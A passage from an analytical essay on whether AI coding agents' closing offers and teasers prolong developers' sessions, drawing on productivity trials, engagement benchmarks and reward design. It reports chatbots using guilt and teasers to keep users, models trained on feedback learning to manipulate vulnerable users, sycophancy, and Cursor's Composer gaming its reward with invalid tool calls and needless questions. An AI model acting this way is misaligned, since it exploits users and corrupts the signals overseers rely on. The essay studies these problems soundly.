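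Her view that Ronacher's tools were disguised losses is plausible for the ones that did not work. But an unused tool is not always a loss, because a person may have built it to learn something or for fun.

Thomas's main quantitative evidence is a trial in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The trial supports her claim that people misjudge their own productivity, but it does not test her explanation, because a person can misjudge speed without being absorbed in the work or wanting to continue.

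### METR's productivity trials

METR ran that trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks they had listed from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had reduced the time they took by about 20%. Fortune reported that the slowdown surprised both the participants and the researchers.

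The size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79% and found the data compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns. This uncertainty affects the misjudgement less, because a belief in a 20% gain would have been wrong even if AI had made no difference to speed.

These results apply to the tools of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% among those ten (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by an estimated 4% among the new recruits (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Neither result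 rules out that AI had no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed also said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem. Some participants also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard to record their time on each task.

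The missing tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four, so it saves two hours in ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate. That inference assumes that developers can roughly tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial showed that their judgement of speed can be poor.

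The refusals are weak evidence of compulsion, because people who avoid a slower or less enjoyable method are acting as they intend. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another hesitated to join because "I really like using AI!"

### Faster work and more valuable work

METR's other estimates from 2026 suggest large gains in speed but smaller gains in value. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have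 skipped. In a sample of eight code contributions from one person, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest increases in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgements. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

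In a METR note with which some colleagues disagree, Kwa (2026) uses the amount of code that researchers at Anthropic produce to estimate their gain. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and other work has not sped up, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times. This would be too high if AI code is wordier than human code, if much of it is barely useful, or if people write it because vibe coding is fun.

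METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same task, making a model-training script run faster, to avoid the problem of people choosing different work. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

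Together, these studies make it likely that agents now speed up many developers, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. But faster work can still be a disguised loss if the result is not worth the time it took. Suppose an agent helps Ruth build an attendance dashboard in one hour instead of ten. The dashboard works perfectly, but if it only ever saves her 15 minutes and she did not enjoy building it, she is still 45 minutes worse off.

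### When a partial result is real progress

A losing spin on a slot machine does nothing to bring the next win closer. Work on a program accumulates, so an unfinished result can be well worth having. One way to judge a turn is to compare the work left before it with the work left afterwards. If *R* is the number of minutes left before the turn, *R*′ the number left after it and *c* the minutes the turn takes, the gain is

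*R* − *R*′ − *c*.

In the earlier example, code with small faults saves 30 minutes (60 − 20 − 10), while code with serious faults loses 40 (60 − 90 − 10). Both are partial successes, and the agent may give both the same cheerful summary.

A failed attempt can also reduce the remaining work by providing information. In an example from Pisklak and colleagues, a novice basketball player whose shot nearly goes in can learn from the miss and throw better next time, but a slot machine player can learn nothing from two cherries and a lemon. In programming, an attempt that rules out one cause of a fault can be useful even if the developer deletes all the code it produced.

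The number of passing tests alone does not show how much work is left. If a booking program passes eleven of twelve tests, the last failure may be a typo that takes a minute to fix, or it may reveal that the program never recorded time zones, in which case much of the code needs to change. A developer has to find out why the test fails before deciding whether the job is nearly done.

Developers can check their sense of progress by writing down how much longer they expect a job to take. Ruth's calendar repair took four turns and 55 minutes. If she had written "ten more minutes" after each of the first three turns, the repeated estimate would have shown her that she was progressing more slowly than she thought.

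## Offers of further work at the moment of stopping

Ruth accepted two suggestions from her agent. A log would record both as accepted offers, but they were not equally useful. A wrong hour in the reminder e-mails would have misled members, whereas tidying the code that handles times could have waited.

### Five kinds of offer

Unprompted offers differ in how much a person loses by ignoring them and how much effort it takes to accept them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which also cover Codex, describe a product or habit of each kind listed below. The examples are invented and use Ruth's booking site.

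| Kind of offer | Example | Where OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a defect | "The reminder e-mails have the same fault." | Codex Security Cloud |
| Closing offer | "Want me to add tests for the time zones?" | Follow-up questions in ChatGPT |
| Pre-filled next prompt | "Add tests for the time zones" appears in Ruth's message box | Composer predictions in Codex |
| Teaser | "One more fault is costing you bookings. Want to know where?" | ChatGPT replies in early 2026 |
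| Message sent while the user is away | A text at breakfast: "I found a way to load the calendar faster." | Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents |

A warning helps the user judge whether the task is finished. Ruth would want to know about a second fault even if she planned to fix it the next day. Codex Security Cloud scans a project's code for security problems, on request or on a schedule, and prepares fixes for a person to review. Customers have to set it up, so they have asked to be warned, though not about any particular problem.

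A teaser can be a warning that leaves out information the user needs. Ruth learns that a fault exists but cannot judge how much it matters without taking another turn. An ordinary closing offer leaves out no such information, though the work it proposes may be worth very little. OpenAI seems to regard some of these offers as a flaw, since its notes for 5 May 2026 list fewer "unnecessary follow-up questions" among the improvements in a new ChatGPT model.

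Composer predictions reached some Codex subscribers in October 2026. After Codex replies, a suggested next message may appear in the box where the user types. The user can accept it with Tab or edit it, and Codex doesn't act on it until the user sends it. The feature is on by default, but users can turn it off in settings. Predictions don't count towards a subscriber's usage limit, but sent messages do. Because the suggestion is worded as the user's own request, a log that stores only sent messages would make a suggested task look like the user's idea.

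A message that arrives after the person has left can start a new session, while the other four kinds usually extend the current one. Dots work towards a goal between conversations, and since late October 2026 they have also been able to text some American subscribers unprompted.

### ChatGPT's teasers

The first complaints about teasers concerned ordinary chat. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lila Shroff of the Atlantic, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. On 7 March 2026, Reddit users compared replies that ended in similar ways. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes a reply about a haircut that mentioned "one very specific mistake" stylists make without saying what it was.

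Four days later, however, PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) reported with approval that ChatGPT had stopped ending its responses with questions that began "Would you like". ChatGPT may have replaced plain offers with teasers, or the PCWorld writer and the Reddit users may have had different versions of it.

On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then a ChatGPT model, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing". The examples included "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…", though the second could just as well introduce an ordinary offer. The announcement included no figures, so it is unclear how common either phrase had been.

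*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports a search for the cause of teasers that tested models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before the user's first message. OpenAI's models produced no teasers in 450 answers to a question about raking a yard, which had often produced them on the ChatGPT website. Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic produced none in 864 answers to questions from a standard test set. The author could still get a teaser on the website on 16 March but not on 17 March, and several models seemed to have started and stopped producing them at the same time.

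This pattern suggests that OpenAI had changed the system prompt. The evidence is indirect, because the author never tested the prompt itself and inferred the start date from complaints on Twitter. But the same tests found ordinary offers of extra work, at rates ranging from 6% of answers for Gemini 3 Flash to 71% for GPT-5.4 mini. The tests used no system prompt, so these offers presumably came from training. GPT-5.3 made them in only 19% of answers, so a model can evidently answer everyday questions without offering more each time. The tests did not cover coding agents.

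In June, OpenAI announced the end of Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that sent subscribers daily updates, and moved such updates into scheduled tasks. Users now have to ask for a daily briefing. A task can run at most once an hour and may pause if the user stays inactive. By late August, a task could also start when somebody changed a pull request on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code.

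Dots went further because they can decide when to message the user, though the user still sets the goal and turns on texting. A developer who trusts the agent to report back may leave the desk earlier, but a text about a calendar page could also bring them back to work at 11pm.

### How an offer can lengthen a session

Without an offer, a developer who wants to keep going has to think of a task, decide whether it is worth doing and describe it. Late in the evening, that effort may be enough to end the session. An agent that ends its reply with an offer supplies both the task and its description. The offer also arrives just when the developer might have checked the time, so they consider whether to accept it instead of whether they are finished.

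An offer of further work can also make stopping harder, even though the agent will wait indefinitely for a reply and closing the laptop still ends the session. People expect questions to get answers, and leaving can feel like turning down an improvement, so a user who would otherwise have drifted away now has to decide against a specific piece of work.

Even a small effect on each decision adds up. Suppose that the chance of continuing after every turn is *c*. The average number of turns in a session is then

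1 + *c* + *c*² + … = 1/(1 − *c*).

If a user has a 0.80 chance of continuing after each turn, the average session has 5 turns. If offers of further work raise that chance to 0.85, the average rises to 6.7 turns. At ten minutes per turn, that adds about 17 minutes.

| Chance of continuing | Average turns | Sessions of more than 10 turns | Sessions of more than 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 10.7% | 1.2% |
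| 0.85 | 6.7 | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 59.9% | 35.8% |

Raising the probability that a developer continues after each turn from 0.80 to 0.85 lengthens the average session by a third but more than triples the share of sessions that exceed 20 turns. For a person who already finds it hard to stop, the same increase of 0.05, from 0.90 to 0.95, doubles the average from 10 turns to 20. An offer that barely affects most developers could therefore cause a few of them to lose a night's sleep.

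The acceptance rate does not show how many extra turns the offers cause. For example, an agent might end 100 turns with an offer when users would have continued after 80 of them anyway. If users accept half of the offers in those 80 cases and a quarter in the other 20, the acceptance rate is 45%, but only five of the 45 accepted offers led to a turn that would not otherwise have happened.

The calculation treats the chance of continuing as constant, although tiredness probably lowers it and a run of successes may raise it. It also leaves out the next day. If Ruth repairs the reminders tonight, she may not need a session tomorrow, so a longer session does not always mean more total time at the computer.

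### Experiments with goodbyes and autoplay

The closest test of a teaser comes from a study of companion apps, which offer chatbots marketed as friends or partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people tell a chatbot that they are leaving. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye. Among the longest conversations, more than half did. An app can therefore often detect when a user means to stop.

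The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The chatbots answered 37% of the 1,200 goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies used guilt to discourage the user from leaving. Others were teasers, such as mentioning a new selfie and asking whether the user wanted to see it.

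De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such replies in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase. People usually write little more after saying goodbye, so even the largest increase may amount to only a few extra messages.

In the last experiment, the tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. The abstract of a later version of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that curiosity did less to keep people chatting when they suspected manipulation.

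These results apply best to teasers, which also rely on curiosity. They apply less well to an offer to add tests, because the developer can see exactly what the agent is proposing and has not said goodbye. Developers may also feel less obliged to be polite to a coding agent than to a chatbot that presents itself as a friend.

Netflix's autoplay feature starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes, and it uses no emotional language. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular viewers to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, and Netflix's records showed what each account had played during the study and in the six months before it.

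Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day, shortened sessions by 17 minutes, and lengthened the gap between episodes by about 24 seconds. The time between sessions did not change, so viewers do not seem to have compensated by coming back sooner. In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, senior author Marshini Chetty describes the experiment as one of the first to isolate a single design of this kind.

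The result is good evidence that a short pause can change how long people continue. But the participants knew that autoplay was off, which may have made them monitor their habits more closely, and many shared their accounts. Netflix can also keep playing after someone falls asleep, whereas a developer must be awake to accept a closing offer, so the effect of a closing offer may well be smaller.

No study discussed here isolates the effect of closing offers in coding agents. The two sets of experiments make it plausible that such offers lengthen sessions, but the increase from 0.80 to 0.85 in the calculation is an assumption.

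### Tests for engagement tactics in models

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also tested how often models use such tactics, but not how people respond. It gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulation, and other models judged the replies. The judges found "user retention" in an average of 77% of the conversations testing for it, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

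Kran and colleagues use "user retention" for attempts to make friends with the user, especially by pretending to be human. They did not measure how many users came back. They also did not count offers of further work, so a coding agent could end every reply with an offer and still score zero.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes a category for replies that steer people towards prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction, one of which is "interaction padding". The researchers showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority and invasions of privacy, but often missed tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour, such as flattery and long-windedness, particularly when they were concentrating on a task.

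Developers are usually concentrating on a task, so asking them whether their agent manipulates them may miss much of the manipulation that occurs. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on website design in which subtle manipulation more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service, while aggressive manipulation provoked a backlash. If offers work the same way, a polite closing offer could keep more people working than an obvious teaser. However, people may also not object to an offer simply because it is useful.

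*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for closing offers and teasers. It defines an engagement hook as a tactic that goes beyond the user's request and prolongs the chat, draws the user back later or makes the user emotionally dependent. Cliffhangers and reminders that the chatbot is always available both count. The benchmark contains 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and checks for hooks and eight other behaviours. Of the 26 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of hooks.

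Counts based only on opening messages may understate the problem. Huang and colleagues also examined longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply contained no violations. Hooks made up 126 of the 273 violations they found in the later replies.

The rates are uncertain because the judges disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 found a hook in 49.3% of replies, while GPT-5.4 found one in 79.3% of the same replies. In a sample of 20 replies, pairs of human annotators agreed 95% of the time. Claude agreed with the annotators in 82.5% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 57.5%. People apparently recognise hooks fairly consistently, but an automatic count depends heavily on which model is used.

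Rephrasing a user's message without changing its meaning changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour. The overall ranking of models is much more stable, since all three judges produced nearly the same order.

*EUDAIMONIA* deliberately selects casual conversation, so its rates do not apply to coding agents. Its definition would also need to change, because a warning about the reminder e-mails extends the conversation beyond what Ruth asked for, but keeping quiet about the fault would serve her worse. Anyone testing coding agents would have to judge whether the user needed the information, which requires knowing the code as well as the reply.

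### Why longer conversations do not prove an effect

Unlike benchmarks, logs of real conversations show what people did next. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reportedly been harmed psychologically by using chatbots. A language model labelled each message with whichever of 28 codes applied, such as one for expressing romantic interest. The researchers then estimated how many more messages followed when a code was present, after allowing for how far the conversation had progressed.

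Conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and they also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These messages might have kept people talking, or the user's state of mind may have caused both the messages and the length of the conversation. A person who is already absorbed in a conversation is more likely to express affection and to receive it in return. In these logs, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest shortly after the user had done so.

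Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such topics "could promote or result from" excessive use. Controlling for a message's position in the conversation does not settle which, because two people at the same point can differ in how much they want to continue. The sample also contains only people who reported harm, with no comparison group. None of the 28 codes covers offers of further work.

The same mistake would be easy to make with coding agents, because large tasks give an agent more to suggest and also take more turns. Suppose 100 sessions on small fixes average 3 turns, and 20 of them contain an offer. Another 100 sessions on new features average 12 turns, and 60 of them contain an offer. Even if offers have no effect on session length, sessions with an offer will average 9.75 turns and sessions without one will average 6.

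## What training rewards select for

An agent ends a reply with an offer because its training or instructions made it likely to. Instructions probably explain ChatGPT's teasers. Training is the more likely source of ordinary offers, since several models made them without a system prompt. Companies publish little about how they reward their models, but enough to work out which rewards would favour offers that users accept but don't benefit from.

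At 21:15, for example, Ruth let the agent gather all the code that handles times into one file. Suppose this tidy-up had broken nothing, taken her 15 minutes and saved her 10 minutes of later work. She would have lost 5 minutes overall and probably never noticed.

### How a user's reaction becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of ideal replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and usually then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that replies with high rewards become more likely. The reward can depend on whether code passes a test, which of two replies a paid rater prefers, or what ordinary users do next.

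To learn from ordinary users, a company logs their reactions and converts each one into a number. It can also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those numbers and score replies that no user has seen.

Let *π* be the probability that a model adds an offer to a reply, and let *r* be the average extra reward that the offer brings. Offers then add *πr* to the average reward, so the average reward rises with *π* whenever *r* is above zero. Training therefore tends to make offers more frequent, even if *r* is small and nobody at the company wants more offers, unless something else in the reward outweighs this gain.

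The result also depends on whether a reply gets credit for later turns. Suppose that training counts the total reward for a session, that the average reward per turn is 0.3, and that offers lengthen the average session from 5 turns to 6.7. The offers then raise the total from 1.5 to about 2. If the average reward per turn is instead −0.1, because the company subtracts reward for the user's time, the same offers lower the total from −0.5 to −0.67.

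### A rating of one reply

Users usually rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down before they know whether an offer in it is worth accepting. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and 60% of ratings are positive for replies without an offer, the average rating is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If an offer to tidy up the code makes replies look more thorough and raises the positive share to 62%, the average rises to 0.24. The offer adds 0.04 to the reward before a user accepts it, and the reward doesn't account for the 5 minutes the user then loses. The reward would fall if users found such offers irritating.

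In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. The company withdrew the update within days. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (discussed in Willison, 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A trial before the release had not stopped the update, because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

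OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so the episode does not isolate the effect of ratings. Sycophancy also persisted in the industry. In Anthropic figures that Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic described these two topics as exceptions, so the rates are weak evidence about coding.

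In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Further safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad replies, helped in some settings and backfired in others.

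Training can encourage pushy offers even when so few users are vulnerable to them, because a model can treat people differently. Suppose a pushy offer raises the average rating by 0.5 among 2% of users and lowers it by 0.1 among the rest. Making the offer to everyone changes the overall average by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.1, or −0.088, so training would discourage it. Making it only to the 2% raises the overall average by 0.01, so training would encourage it. For a coding agent, the cue to make the offer might be that a developer has accepted ten in a row at 1am. The result from simulated users cannot show how often this happens in real products, but it means that a low average rate of pushy offers could hide a high rate among the people least able to resist them.

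### Acceptance of a suggestion

Cursor, which makes a code editor, rewards its Tab model for making suggestions that developers accept. The model predicts a developer's next edit and displays it, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe this training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor takes up to two hours to deploy a new version and collect data on which of its suggestions people accept.

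The aim was to interrupt programmers less often with wrong suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had used a separate filter for this. An outside programmer who examined Copilot in 2022 found that the filter calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used the reward to train the Tab model itself to decide when to show nothing.

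In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward is above zero only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only then. For any other threshold *t*, a company can set the reward at 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

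The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, people accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected far fewer. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new model would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Training on user behaviour can evidently make software interrupt people less.

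The same formula would work less well for closing offers. The table applies it to three offers that Ruth's agent might make, with invented figures for acceptance and time. It leaves out the few seconds it takes to read an offer.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Minutes saved if accepted | Average reward | Average minutes saved per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the code that handles times | 0.40 | −5 | +0.15 | −2 |
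| Add tests for time zones | 0.40 | 20 | +0.15 | 8 |
| Replace an outdated security library | 0.20 | 120 | −0.05 | 24 |

This reward measures only whether the user accepts an offer. The tidy-up earns the same reward as the tests, although it loses the user two minutes on average and the tests save eight. The security update saves far more time than the tests, but training would discourage it because most people turn it down.

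Acceptance is better evidence of value for Cursor's edits than it would be for closing offers, because a developer can read the whole suggested edit before pressing Tab. The work proposed in a closing offer does not exist yet, so accepting it shows little more than that the idea sounded good.

### Survival of the edit

A company can also base the reward on whether the agent's code stays in the project. Suppose an edit earns 1 if it survives and −1 if the developer removes it. If the chance of survival is *s*, the average reward is 2*s* − 1, which is above zero when *s* is above 0.5. The harmless tidy-up scores very well because the code works and Ruth has no reason to undo it. With a 0.9 chance of survival, it earns 0.8 on average.

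Training that rewards code for surviving might reward even the tidy-up that broke the calendar page. Ruth repaired the damage instead of reversing the change, so much of the faulty edit survived along with the repairs, and the whole detour could count as a series of successes. Such training would not reward more obvious waste, such as the oversized RocketSim change that its developer abandoned. But it would reward an unused feature that causes no trouble as much as one that people use.

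Cursor tracks survival for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the model's live training. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so developers may use one version in the morning and another in the afternoon.

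The company ran A/B tests that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Edits from the improved model stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements in things developers care about. The published results do not include the number of turns or the length of sessions, so the improved model could have made sessions longer or shorter.

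Live training also taught Composer two tricks. The first was to send invalid tool requests, such as garbled commands to open a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor initially discarded any example that contained an invalid request, so Composer received no penalty for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

The other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, and code it never wrote could not lower its score. In a simplified version, a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1 and a question scores 0. If the chance of a good edit is *q*, editing scores 2*q* − 1 on average, so asking a question scores higher whenever *q* is below 0.5. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but nothing in the reward kept it from asking more and more questions. Without intervention,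 the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Here training favoured an extra turn for a reason unrelated to the user's needs. A similar flaw could produce useless offers of further work, which might be harder to detect than unnecessary clarifying questions. Too many offers would increase the number of edits, which could look like progress, whereas too many questions reduced it.

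Jackson and colleagues argue that live training exposes such tricks sooner than simulated training, because real users have work to finish and are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". The tidy-up is a hard case for this argument because Ruth would not complain about a loss she never noticed.

### Return the next day

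The effect of a reward for returning is less predictable. If Ruth finishes the useless tidy-up, it gives her no new reason to come back, and a late night may even put her off. If she stops halfway, she has to come back to a half-working site. If, for example, 50% of users return the day after a finished task and 55% after an unfinished one, a reward of 1 for each return averages 0.05 higher for offers that leave work unfinished, whether or not the work was worth starting.

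Whether a user returns the next day is also a noisy signal, because it depends on everything that happened during the day and on whether the person has work to do the next day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 50% to 51%, a company would need about 39,000 users in each of two groups. A large company can easily run a test of that size, so retention is a practical way to choose between two versions of a product, but it is a poor way to grade a single reply.

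Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, avoided this problem by using a faster signal. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled replies automatically by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message and unengaging if the conversation ended there. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

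The reward model improved steadily with more data. When it was trained on 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The system selected among the chatbot's replies without retraining it, so reinforcement learning on the same signal might have had a different effect. GPT-J, the underlying model, was also much smaller than current models, and people used the app for entertainment.

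The experiment is still the clearest evidence that a company can successfully select for longer conversations. Its simplest label, whether the user sent another message, would be a very poor fit for a coding agent. A closing offer would count as a success even if Ruth replied "no thanks", while fixing her e-mails would count as a failure if she then closed the laptop.

People who have longer conversations with a chatbot do not always use it more often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's former chatbot Zo, found that the tenth of users with the longest sessions started fewer sessions than average, while the tenth who started the most had shorter sessions. These are correlations, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but they suggest that rewarding a model when users return could favour shorter sessions than rewarding it for long ones.

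According to its August 2025 post, OpenAI also pays attention to whether people come back to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It did not say that return visits are part of any training reward. Return visits are a flawed measure of usefulness because a developer who cannot stop also comes back every day.

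### Rewards that favour fewer turns

Most reinforcement learning for coding agents does not reward them for prolonging a session. According to Jackson and colleagues, models like Composer learn mainly in simulated coding environments, where the model works on a realistic problem and a program scores the result. If the environment includes no simulated user, nobody can accept an offer, so making one does not raise the score. A teaser that held back part of the solution would lower it. Such training should also reduce the partial successes that make developers send another prompt.

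Rewards from real users can have the same effect if they include a penalty for complaints. Suppose that a company uses the simplified Tab reward for closing offers but subtracts a penalty *w* whenever the resulting work leads to a dissatisfied message. If *d* is the chance of such a message after the user accepts, the average reward becomes

*p* − 0.25 − *wpd*.

With an acceptance chance of 0.4 and a complaint chance of 0.2, the expected gain in reward from the offer is 0.15 − 0.08*w*, which is negative when the penalty *w* is above about 1.9. The penalty would not discourage the harmless tidy-up, because it works and almost nobody complains about it. To discourage it, the company would have to reduce the model's reward for the extra time the user spends, which requires estimating how long the user would have spent without the offer.

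Longer tasks may strengthen this opposing case. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return every few hours or less often. Users would then judge a complete result instead of one edit, which should make the signal more accurate. They would also see fewer closing offers because the agents would send fewer replies.

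These arguments count strongly against the idea that all training for helpfulness rewards long sessions, but they do not explain why agents make closing offers. The model could have learned this habit in supervised fine-tuning, for example, and a reward that ignores offers cannot remove it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, contains sample replies that end with an offer. In one approved reply, the model declines to reproduce a whole book and offers a summary or an analysis of its themes, "if you like". In another, a recipe assistant declines to discuss sport and asks whether it can help find a recipe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that such examples also demonstrate the desired style. An alternative is welcome after a refusal, but a model that imitates many of these replies may learn to end ordinary replies the same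 way.

### What companies say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both reject engagement for its own sake. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its models, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not "because we feel a compulsion to". It accepts reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". That standard is close to following a person's considered intention, and it would rule out encouraging Ruth to work past nine every night if she regretted it each morning.

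The constitution also distinguishes between mentioning a problem and taking on more work. Because the user presumably wants the whole program to work, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but it need not fix them. This supports a warning about the reminder e-mails more than it supports the tidy-up, which doesn't fix a bug.

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* barred models from pursuing revenue for the company as a goal. For longer tasks, it told them to agree on the scope in a way that prevents unnecessary interactions, and warned that repeated requests for trivial confirmations could teach users to approve everything automatically. In March 2026, OpenAI described a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which time is beneficial, since an acceptance rate doesn't measure that.

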